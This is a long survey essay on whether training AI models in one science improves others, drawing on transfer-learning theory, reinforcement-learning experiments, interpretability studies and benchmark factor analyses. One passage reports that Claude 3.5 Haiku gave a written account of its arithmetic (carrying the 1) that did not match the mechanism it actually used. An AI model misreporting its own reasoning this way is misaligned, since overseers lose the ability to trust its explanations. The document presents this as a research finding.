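*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) uses handwriting as an example. Correcting for a character's tilt and size first makes every character easier to recognise, so a learner that discovers this step on some characters will learn others faster. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it to learn 2,600 new ones.

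For a learner working on n related tasks, Baxter shows that the number of examples required per task grows in proportion to

a + b/n

where a is what a task would need if the right features were already known, and b reflects how hard the features are to find. The tasks share the cost of finding the features, so with enough of them each needs little more than a.

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, calculate how much a new task saves. Suppose each problem has d = 1,000 input measurements, and the answer depends on only k = 10 features, each a weighted sum of the measurements. A learner starting from scratch has to estimate 1,000 weights, while one that knows the features only has to estimate 10. Apart from constants and logarithms, the errors are

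from scratch: d/n₂

with shared features: dk/(n₁T) + k/n₂

where n₂ is the number of examples from the new task and T is the number of earlier tasks, with n₁ examples each. To bring the error down to 0.1, the learner starting from scratch needs 10,000 examples. Now suppose another learner has done 100 earlier tasks with 2,000 examples each. Its features contribute an error of 10,000/200,000 = 0.05, so the final part can contribute another 0.05, which takes 200 examples. The new task therefore needs 200 examples instead of 10,000.

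The second learner has used far more data in total, since it needed 200,000 examples to find the features. Such transfer is useful when the earlier fields have plenty of data and the new one has little. This is the situation in a young or thinly documented science, where the original argument most depends on transfer.

*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) proves similar results for a much wider class of learners, including ones whose features come from a deep neural network. For yes-or-no questions with 1,000 inputs and 10 features, knowing the features perfectly again cuts the data a new task needs by a factor of about 100.

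These savings depend on what Tripuraneni and colleagues call task diversity, which means that the earlier tasks must together cover the features the new one needs. If all 100 earlier tasks use the same nine features and the new one depends on a tenth, more practice on the earlier tasks won't reveal it. If a few of them use the tenth feature slightly, the learner can find it but will need much more data. In the simplest version of the theory, the learner needs at least ten earlier tasks to identify ten features.

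An expert chemist has certainly done more than ten of the thousands of tasks in chemistry. But these tasks may still rely on the same features, such as composition, temperature and energy, and seldom require anyone to picture how layers of rock folded. Lehman and colleagues found that graduate students improved mainly at the kinds of reasoning their own subjects exercised, which fits this pattern. The theory suggests that someone who knows some physics, chemistry and biology could be better prepared for geology than someone who has practised chemistry three times as long.

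The theorems also require the inputs to be alike. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that every task draws its inputs from the same distribution. Du and colleagues allow differences, as long as the earlier inputs vary in all the ways that the new ones do. Spectra and geological maps would meet neither condition unless an earlier step converted them to a common form, as a language model might do by describing both in words.

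Baxter's guarantee for new tasks holds only on average, for tasks from the same "environment" as the earlier ones. Even if the best rules built on the learned features average 5% error across new tasks, up to a quarter of those tasks could have an error of 20% or more, and a new science might easily be among them.

More fundamentally, all these results assume that a small set of shared features exists. They show that an expert would learn a new science faster if the sciences shared such features and the expert's training had covered them. Finding out whether trained networks have these features requires measurement.

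### The same training with opposite effects

Representation theory explains how earlier training can save data, but not why a model gets worse at some subjects after training on another. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, address this with both experiments and a mathematical model. (They are a different group from the Cheng and colleagues who compared six kinds of problem.)

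They used reinforcement learning to train two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, which came from Huan and colleagues' study. Training lasted 200 steps, and in each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems. They then tested both models on four mathematics benchmarks and 14 others. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
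|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Other science questions | 42.2 | 46.4 | 36.7 | 32.5 |
| Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Use of software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Questions about a conversation | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

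On eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, including both science tests, one model improved and the other got worse. Mathematics training seemed to improve Qwen's performance in science and worsen Gemma's, so no single number can describe the transfer from mathematics to science.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model family, because Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and Qwen had not. Qwen therefore had more to gain from learning to present its answers properly, which probably explains much of its 42-point rise on questions about a conversation. Gemma also improved by only about two points on average in mathematics, compared with 12 for Qwen, so the training changed it less. Some of Gemma's small losses elsewhere may be noise, but on six of the eight tests where the models' scores moved in opposite directions, both scores changed by more than two points.

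Some of the losses came from changes in habit. In one test of tool use, the Qwen model had to request five facts about axolotls from a database. Before training, it made one correct request and stopped. After training, it made the same request, then generated made-up conversation and repeated the request, and the answer was marked wrong.

Cheng and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen with 5,000 programming problems added to the mathematics. It did better than the copy trained on mathematics alone, not only at programming but also at mathematics, scoring 46.2% on AIME 2024 compared with 33.1%. Both copies trained for the same number of steps, so the mixed copy probably saw slightly fewer mathematics problems. This is some of the better evidence that one subject can help with another, but each kind of training was run only once, and programming may have been a better way of eliciting what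 Qwen already knew.

### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

To find out what had changed, Cheng and colleagues had Qwen answer each of 240 questions 16 times before mathematics training and 16 times after. They used another language model to group the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies were not necessarily new, because a strategy that the base model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

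In their mathematical model, a system answers a problem in two stages. It first chooses a strategy from a fixed list, then carries it out. Its chance of success is

the sum, over valid strategies, of (chance of choosing the strategy) × (chance of carrying it out correctly)

Training changes how often the system chooses each strategy on the training problems, and this change carries over to a new problem to the extent that the system represents the new problem and the training problems similarly. A strategy's support on the new problem is the sum of that problem's similarities to the training problems the strategy can solve. Suppose a geology problem has a similarity of 0.6 to one training problem and 0.4 to another. If writing an equation solves only the first training problem and working backwards from the final state solves both, their supports are 0.6 and 1.0.

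*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) proposes using a model's gradients, the directions in which training would adjust its internal numbers, to estimate whether a training step that helps in one domain would also help in others. Developers could then favour the domains that help most widely.

In Cheng and colleagues' theory, the strategies with the most support on the new problem form a set S, and the ones that can actually solve it form a set M. If training continues until it settles, with a vanishingly small penalty for moving away from the base model, the system uses only strategies in S. It keeps its original preferences among them. The chance of choosing a valid strategy becomes

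π₀(S∩M) / π₀(S)

where π₀ is the base model's probability of choosing a strategy in the given set, and S∩M contains the strategies that are both favoured and valid.

Suppose the base model has three strategies for a geology problem. It writes an equation (strategy 1) with probability 0.5, works backwards from the final state (strategy 2) with probability 0.3, and eliminates possibilities (strategy 3) with probability 0.2.

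| Favoured by training (S) | Valid for the problem (M) | Chance of a valid strategy before | Calculation | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.8 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 0 / 0.5 | 0 |

In the top row, training removes the tempting but useless equation, and the chance of success doubles even though the model has learned no geology. In the middle row, training also removes a strategy that would have worked. In the bottom row, it leaves only the equation, which can't solve the problem, so the model always fails. A model could therefore get better at mathematics and worse at geology without losing any geological knowledge.

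The formula also shows how the same training can help one model and harm another. Suppose training favours two of four strategies, and only two of the four are valid for the new problem, one that training favours and one that it doesn't.

| Strategy | Model A's preference | Model B's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured and valid | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Favoured but not valid | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Valid but not favoured | 0.1 | 0.4 |
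| Neither | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Both models start with a 0.5 chance of choosing a valid strategy. After training, Model A's chance is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and Model B's is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. In general, training helps if valid strategies are more common among the strategies it favours than among all the strategies the base model uses. The same chemistry training can therefore raise one model's geology score and lower another's, even if the two scores were equal before training.

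Something like this may have happened with Qwen and Gemma, but Cheng and colleagues did not predict which scores would rise from measurements of either model's preferences on the tests. They compared strategies before and after training only for Qwen. Because S, M and π₀ are unknown, the theory is compatible with almost any pattern of gains and losses, so the experiments support it only weakly.

### What the theory assumes

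The formula is exact under four assumptions. The list of strategies is finite and the same for all problems. The features by which the system compares problems stay fixed during training. The training problems do not overlap in these features, though the results extend to cases where no problem's features are a combination of the others'. Finally, the system can learn the right answers to all the training problems.

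Assuming a vanishing penalty makes the results more extreme than they would be in practice. In the limit, a strategy with a support of 0.99 disappears if another has 1.0. With a larger penalty, the change is gradual. If the penalty's strength β is 0.2 and the system has become nearly perfect at the training problems, training multiplies each preference by about exp(support/β). In the top row of the three-strategy table, if the equation has a support of 0.6 and the other two strategies have 1.0, the chance of choosing the valid strategy then rises from 0.3 to about 0.53, compared with 0.6 under a vanishing penalty.

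Cheng and colleagues also assume that training doesn't change how well the system carries out strategies on the new problem, which lets them get from choosing a valid strategy to solving the problem. If the model can work backwards correctly 70% of the time, its success rate in the top row rises from 21% to 42%. This assumption excludes much of what people mean by a shared skill. A chemistry student who gets better at algebra will also make fewer algebraic mistakes in geology, but in this theory, practice can only change which approach the student tries first.

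The theory also helps explain why imitation tends to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards every strategy that solves a training problem, whereas imitation strengthens only the one in the worked example. If a problem can be solved by an equation or by elimination and the teacher always uses an equation, a model that imitates the teacher will become less likely to use elimination.

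Cheng and colleagues trained both models to imitate 40,000 solutions by Qwen3-32B. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, while Qwen got worse on ten and improved on four. They suggest that the teacher's strategies were closer to those the smaller Qwen already tended to use. But both imitating models scored 0% on the collection of science questions, which limited answers to 4,096 tokens. They had learned to write long chains of reasoning, so they may have run out of space before answering. On GPQA-Diamond, which allowed much longer answers, the imitating Qwen scored 56.1%, well above the 47.3% from reinforcement learning.

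### Rare strategies and the limits of prediction

Changing a model's preferences among strategies can also make it look as if it has gained a new ability. If a base model chooses the only valid strategy once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of using it in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the rate to once in 100, the model is almost certain to use it. A test that allows 1,024 attempts would probably make the base model look unable to solve the problem, even though it could already use the strategy.

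On one puzzle about moving boxes, Gemma went from 0 to 749 successes in 1,024 attempts after mathematics training. This doesn't prove that training created the ability, because the base model's true success rate could have been as high as about 0.3%. Across all 100 such puzzles, the number Gemma solved at least once rose from 16 to 30, but its average success rate on a single attempt fell from 9.1% to 7.3%.

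The opposite happened on AIME 2024, where Qwen's single-attempt score more than doubled but the number of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 27 of 30 to 25. This is weak evidence that the model lost abilities, since the base model had solved one of the two lost problems three times and the other only once.

Even within one training run, a model's scores are harder to predict in subjects it isn't being trained on. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to Qwen's scores over the first 200 steps to forecast its scores up to step 350. The forecasts for mathematics were reliable, while those for programming and planning were more often wrong. A developer who sees a chemistry model's geology score rising early in training therefore can't safely assume that it will keep rising.

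## Whether the same parts of a network serve different subjects

Test scores can't show whether trained networks have such shared features. A model that scores 80% in both chemistry and geology might use the same mechanism for both, or an unrelated mechanism for each. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, have several ways to tell these cases apart.

### Which documents an answer depends on

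If a model's answers in two subjects depended on the same training documents, it had probably learned something from them that both subjects use. The exact test would be to remove a document, retrain the model and see how the answer changes, but this is far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

influence of document x = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

L(x) is the model's error in predicting the document, H describes how the total training error curves as the model's parameters change, and f is the logarithm of the answer's probability. The product −H⁻¹ · ∇L(x) estimates how the parameters would shift if the document counted for more in training, and ∇f converts that shift into a change in f. An influence of 1 means the document makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

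Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions. The top 500 documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the maths questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero.

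The influential documents for maths often showed a procedure instead. For 16 of the 20 questions about the slope of a line through two points, the smaller model's top 100 documents included code or text giving the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), and the larger model's did for all 20. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, so the models had apparently learned a method rather than a list of answers.

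But Ruis and colleagues found that a document's influence mostly did not carry over from one kind of maths problem to another. Finding a slope and working out (7 − 4) × 7 both take subtraction, yet the two kinds of problem depended on largely different documents. Chemistry and geology are less alike than these problems, so they may share even less. However, the method could have missed some overlap, because it searched only a small sample of the pretraining data and its estimates left out attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens. General reasoning skills might be located there.

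Later evidence is mixed. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) traced the influence of fine-tuning data and found that maths examples helped with programming and vice versa, especially hard maths problems and easy programming ones. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) used data generated by simple algorithms and found that different kinds of data improved different skills.

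### Features that appear in many contexts

Training documents show where an ability came from, but not how the network uses it. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens and a block of neurons transforms it. A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often describe the network's activity in terms of "features", which are patterns that each correspond to something recognisable, such as smallness or a number ending in 6.

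In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) mapped which of 30 million features activated which others in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024. They then tested the maps by suppressing or swapping features in the model itself.

In one experiment, researchers asked a language model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Mostly the same features for "opposite" and "small" were active in all three languages, while other features represented which language to answer in. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues saw a similar pattern in models they had trained on controlled mixtures of languages (*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*,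 2025).

It is not too surprising that a network treats a French sentence and its Chinese translation alike, since they have the same meaning. Two sciences are not translations of each other, so Lindsey and colleagues' work on addition is closer to the question. One feature responds when the model has to add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gives an answer ending in 5. It was active on the sum 36 + 59, in a table of astronomical observations where a measurement began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, and in academic citations. The journal *Polymer*, for example, published volume 36 in 1995, and the model apparently worked out the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

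This is good evidence that the same small mechanism works in astronomy, bibliography and plain arithmetic. It gives limited support to the shared-skill claim, since a network that learned this sum from one subject could use it in another. It is unclear how common such reuse is, because Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose their examples from those successes.

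### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Children learn one procedure for addition that works for any two numbers. If language models had general procedures like this, those procedures would be good candidates for parts of the network that different subjects share. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for a general arithmetic procedure in four models and found a large collection of narrow rules instead (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*).

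The researchers located the relevant parts by activation patching. While the model works on 226 − 68, they replace one part's activity with the activity it had on another problem, such as 21 + 17. If the answer shifts towards 38, that part matters for arithmetic. They repeated this for single neurons in Llama3-8B and found that about 200 neurons per layer in the middle and later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to get most answers right.

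One of the neurons Nikankin and colleagues studied becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range slightly more likely to be the output. Others respond to other patterns, such as one of the two inputs falling in a certain range. No single neuron computes 226 − 68, but their combined effect favors the correct answer, 158. The researchers could classify 91% of the most important neurons as following rules of this kind. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so even addition and subtraction were partly separate.

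Claude 3.5 Haiku also combined rough rules to add 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92 and another determined that it ended in 5, which together gave 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. Similar written explanations of a model's answers in chemistry and geology are therefore poor evidence that it used the same process in both.

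Even narrow rules can be shared across subjects, however. The feature for 6 + 9 does only one thing, but it does it in many subjects. A chemist's expertise could consist of thousands of such rules, and its transfer to geology would depend on how many of them also apply there.

A network may not use the same parts even throughout one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 32 variants of four tasks, including arithmetic. The circuit for one variant, meaning the parts that together produce the answer, often failed to explain the model's behaviour on another variant of the same task. Results for logic are more encouraging. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) used artificial problems to identify attention heads important for deduction, and disabling them also damaged performance on two established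 logic tests. On the artificial problems, removing three kinds of head together reduced correct reasoning nearly to zero, although the models still wrote text in the form of a proof.

### Switching parts off

The most direct way to compare subjects is to disable the parts that matter for one and see whether performance in the other suffers. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this with 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks tested language, social reasoning, formal reasoning and physical reasoning. They matched each kind to a different network in the human brain, with formal reasoning matched to the multiple-demand network. Formal reasoning covered arithmetic, logic and code, while physical reasoning included questions about what floats or which surface reflects sunlight.

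To find the important neurons, the researchers gave a model two versions of a problem that differed in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Each neuron's score was

(activity on the original − activity on the altered version) × (effect on the answer of a small change in activity)

They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activity with that from the altered version, and tested the model on every other task.

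| Source of the disabled neurons | Drop in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind (%) | Drop on tasks of other kinds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Maths, logic and code evidently have a lot in common inside these models, which fits the experiments in which training on one improved performance on the others. Everyday physics depends mostly on other neurons, which counts against a single mechanism for all of science. Every science might still use the same few mechanisms in different proportions.

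The scoring method probably exaggerates the separation. Suppose a neuron helps the model keep its place in a calculation, and is equally active on 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Its score is then zero, so the method won't select it even if the model can't calculate without it. Much of what people mean by general reasoning would behave like this neuron. Han and colleagues got similar results when they set the selected neurons to zero or to their average, but they had selected them with the same scoring method. Their tasks also called for very short answers, so the models had no chance to plan or check their work.

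The same model can also seem to have one shared mechanism or many separate ones, depending on how finely researchers divide it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five smaller models. They first examined whole attention heads and whole blocks of neurons. By one of their two methods, disabling the parts important for a task lowered performance on it by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the parts important for other tasks. When they examined single neurons, each task depended much more on its own neurons.

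The two methods also disagreed about which parts were important. Their circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 at the coarser level, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), whereas one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The single neurons didn't reliably describe a task either, because those that recurred in at least half the examples made up only about 4% of the important neurons in a typical example.

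### Models with separate experts

Many language models use a design called mixture of experts. Each layer contains dozens of separate blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Despite the name, nobody assigns the experts to subjects. If the sciences needed different computations, one might expect the router to send chemistry tokens to some experts and biology tokens to others.

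*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that different subjects mostly use the same parts of a network. It compared nine groups of subjects, including mathematics, physics, chemistry and biomedicine, in three models. In one of them, OLMoE, each layer has 64 subnetworks, called experts, and uses eight at a time. The overlap between the top eight experts for two subject groups averaged 0.87, which means they usually had seven or eight in common. Two random sets of eight would share one on average.

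But the researchers normally recorded the routing at the last token of a multiple-choice prompt, when the model is about to choose an option whatever the subject. Some of the shared experts may therefore just help it answer in the right form. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that tokens common to all domains account for part of the sharing. Even within shared experts, each domain relied more on particular neurons.

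*KEEP* (2026) measured how much the experts contribute as well as how often the router picks them. The best fixed quarter of the experts for one domain accounted for 79–91% of the total importance, compared with 64–82% for a single quarter chosen for all domains. Most of the contribution therefore comes from experts shared across domains, but a noticeable part does not. It is unclear whether the shared part is reasoning or grammar, since questions in every science also need articles, verbs and punctuation.

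### New steps or better timing

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved science scores in several of the training experiments. It may have taught models new reasoning steps, or only when to use steps they already had. To find out which, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues built hybrids of a base model and its further-trained version (*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, 2025).

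The researchers first sorted the sentences in the trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a steering direction, a pattern of activity that makes the base model take that step when added to its own activity. In the hybrid, the base model wrote the solution, while signals from the trained model determined which direction to add and when.

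For four models trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the improvement in maths. For the largest of these, accuracy on school-level word problems was 69.5% for the base model, 95.5% for the hybrid and 97.2% for the trained model. Hybrids that used random directions did worse than the base model. For four models trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions, the hybrids recovered only 11% of the improvement. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps, whereas imitation teaches it new ones, though they concede that the low figure could also reflect a weakness of their method.

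If reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, a model that learns when to check a result in chemistry might also know when to check one in geology, and its gain in geology would be elicitation of existing skills. But the experiment covered only maths, and the steering directions were trained to reproduce the further-trained model's next words, so they may have carried over some of what that model had learned.

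*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) is consistent with this account. Removing the most important layers cut maths accuracy by 60–80%, compared with at most 10–30% for trivia questions, and the same layers were important before and after further training. However, *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) identified attention heads that became important for mathematical reasoning only during further training, including reinforcement learning. Both results could be right, because a layer can stay important while the heads within it change.

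*Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) tested steering across subjects by adding a direction fitted on maths while four small models answered logic and programming questions. Performance rose in both, by 1.5 to 3 percentage points in programming when each model had eight attempts. These gains are modest, and a direction that merely made the models more thorough could produce them. A model's response to steering in one subject also does not predict its response in another. In *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026), the ranking of models by how well steering corrected their errors reversed completely between a factual test and school-level maths.

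### Models of molecules, materials and proteins

Language models learn about matter from human writing, while other scientific models learn directly from chemical formulas, atomic positions or protein sequences. If models trained on such different data represented matter internally in the same way, it would suggest that the sciences of matter share a structure that a learner can find.

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models by giving pairs of them the same structures and checking whether both represented the same ones as similar to each other. There was significant agreement between the representations of models given a molecule as a string of text and those of models given its atoms' positions. The more accurately a model predicted the energy of materials, the more its representations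 resembled those of the best model.

The results were different for unfamiliar structures. Most of the models that work from atomic positions had trained on materials, and when the researchers gave them very different molecules, nearly all produced representations containing little information. By some measures the models then resembled each other more than before, because they had all lost the same distinctions. Similarity between models is therefore not always a sign of understanding.

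This result weakens the transfer argument, which is most useful where the new field is unlike the old one. Training data also affected a model's representations more than its design did. Two versions of the MACE model, one trained on small molecules and the other on materials, had very different representations despite their similar design. The agreement on familiar structures is also between different models representing the same matter, whereas transfer requires one model to use the same parts on different matter.

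Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, studied Walrus, a model that predicts how physical simulations develop. They averaged its internal activity over flows with vortices and subtracted the average over smooth flows. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activity produced vortices in a smooth flow, and subtracting it removed them from a turbulent one. Adding the same direction in other systems increased rotation in a simulation of colliding gases and turned moving spots into spirals in a chemical reaction, where fluid vortices don't exist.

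The direction evidently has an effect in both physics and chemistry. It is less certain what the direction represents, because a feature that encoded only spiral shapes, and not why fluids or chemicals form them, would have the same effect. Fear and colleagues leave open whether the altered simulations are physically realistic. Walrus's training data also included all these systems, so the experiment doesn't show that learning about fluids helped it with chemistry.

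### From shared parts to shared reasoning

When two subjects use the same part of a network, the overlap can have little to do with reasoning. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that attention heads identified on symbolic problems also affected answers to problems in ordinary language. But both tasks required a yes-or-no answer, so the heads may have helped weigh the evidence or only helped produce the answer. A shared part can also do different jobs in different tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that an attention head shared by two tasks often produces a different output in each.

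Similar overall activity is even weaker evidence that different subjects use the same parts of a network. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports correlations above 0.98 between a small model's activity patterns for maths, physics and engineering. The researchers could also identify a question's subject from its pattern, so these nearly identical patterns still differ by subject.

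For a stronger test, researchers could copy an intermediate result from a problem in one science into a problem in another and predict how the answer should change. Suppose a chemistry problem states that a reactant has a half-life of 10 minutes and that 25% of it is left. Two half-lives have passed, so the answer is 20 minutes. In a geology problem, 12.5% of a radioactive isotope remains in a rock, so three half-lives have passed. Researchers could copy the activity that represents "three half-lives" from the geology problem into the chemistry problem. If the model uses the same reasoning in both, it should now answer 30 minutes.

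Researchers would also have to copy the activity for "three" from a sentence about three cats. If that also changed the answer to 30 minutes, the two sciences might share only a representation of the number. The effect should also appear with other numbers, wordings and answer formats.

Even a successful transplant would show only that a trained model uses the same step in both sciences, and it could have learned that step from both. To support the shared-skill claim, researchers would need to train a copy of the model on chemistry, confirm that its geology score had risen, and find the internal changes that improved its chemistry. If undoing those changes also removed the gain in geology, while undoing equally large changes elsewhere did not, the chemistry training would have improved something the model also uses for geology. To test the faster-learning claim, they would undo the changes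 before teaching the model geology and see whether it then needed more examples.

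## Whether models good at one science are good at the others

Published test scores cover hundreds of models, while experiments on the internals of networks cover only a few at a time. If models use the same internal mechanisms for physics and chemistry, those that do well in one should usually do well in the other.

### Finding a common factor

Researchers look for this pattern with factor analysis and a close relative, principal component analysis. Both try to reproduce a table of scores from a few numbers per model. Take four invented models:

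| Model | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49 | 35 | 51 |
| B | 51 | 45 | 69 |
| C | 61 | 55 | 79 |
| D | 79 | 65 | 81 |

The average scores are 60 in physics, 50 in chemistry and 70 in biology. Model B is 9 points below average in physics, 5 below in chemistry and 1 below in biology, a mean of 5 below. If only overall ability mattered, B would score 55, 45 and 65. Its real scores differ from these by −4, 0 and +4.

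The squares of the 12 deviations from the subject averages add up to 1,628. The squares of the differences that overall ability doesn't explain add up to 128. Overall ability, a single number per model, therefore accounts for 1,500/1,628, or 92%, of the variation. The other 8% forms a second component, which separates models that lean towards physics (A and D) from those that lean towards biology (B and C).

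Factor analysis also excludes variation that appears in only one test, so the shares it reports are shares of the remaining "common" variation. Researchers often decide how many factors are real by comparing them with the factors that random numbers would produce. A large first factor, like the human g factor, shows that scores rise and fall together but not why.

### From several factors to one

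Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The *ADELE technical blog* lists them as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that one component explained most of the variation. Ilić and Gignac (2024) also found a single general factor, using 591 models and 12 tests. A later group found eight factors using 60 models. Zhu (2026) points out in *One Capability or Many?* that the number of factors depends as much on the rule for keeping them as on the data.

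Zhu analysed a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. It had complete scores on 12 tests for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first component accounted for 79% of the variation, and no other component was larger than random data would produce. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten tests, but its scores come from the same leaderboard, so it does not independently confirm Zhu's result.

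A single score still leaves out some information about a model's abilities. Zhu predicted models' scores on tests of professional work from their scores on the other tests. A plain average of those scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The gain was small, and the average did better with a different family of prediction methods.

The research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a general capability index. According to its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of the underlying data accounts for about half of the variation. This is less than Zhu found, perhaps because the benchmarks are more varied, including video games and operating a computer. GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the graduate-level science test, has the largest weight in this component, and competition mathematics is close behind. So models that are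 good at science questions tend to be good at mathematics too.

Once the first component is removed, the clearest remaining pattern is what a colleague of the post's author recognised as "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at long computer tasks and relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The pattern is only borderline significant, but it matches what Anthropic was trying to build.

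These studies provide little evidence about individual sciences, because GPQA scores usually combine physics, chemistry and biology. Leaderboards also list mainly general-purpose models. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its own domain, and AlphaFold cannot be run on most of these tests. If leaderboards included many such systems, the general factor would shrink.

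### Physics, chemistry and biology compared

The overall score on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard questions written by experts, can also hide differences between subjects. *ReThinker* (2026) counts 2,158 text-only questions, of which 45% are mathematics, 10% biology and medicine, 9% physics and 5% chemistry. A model that gained 20 points in mathematics and nothing elsewhere would gain 9 points overall. So Claude Fable 5's overall score of 55.5% on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* is little evidence of how good it is at chemistry. Even separate subject scores would be rough, because chance alone can move a score on the 101 chemistry questions by about 10 points either way.

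Faulty questions can also make a model look worse at one subject than it is. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviews 99 of HLE's physics questions and finds 16 with official answers that are wrong or physically impossible. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) likewise attributes apparent model errors on other physics benchmarks to the tests themselves or to the marking.

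A better comparison comes from Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceArena*. They tested 14 models, released between December 2025 and May 2026, on seven physics olympiads, five in chemistry and one in biology. Giving each contest equal weight, these are the average percentages for some of the models:

| Model | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5 | 86.3 | 95.1 |
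| Qwen3.7-Max | 83.4 | 74.1 | 77.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.1 | 71.7 | 91.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7 | 73.2 | 72.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4 | 72.1 | 89.8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 67.7 | 67.4 | 91.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 65.5 | 56.6 | 74.4 |
| Average of all 14 | 77.5 | 71.7 | 83.6 |

The subject averages differ by 12 points, while the best and worst models in any one science are 24 to 30 points apart. The score therefore varies about twice as much between models as between sciences, although the gap between subjects also depends on how hard each contest was.

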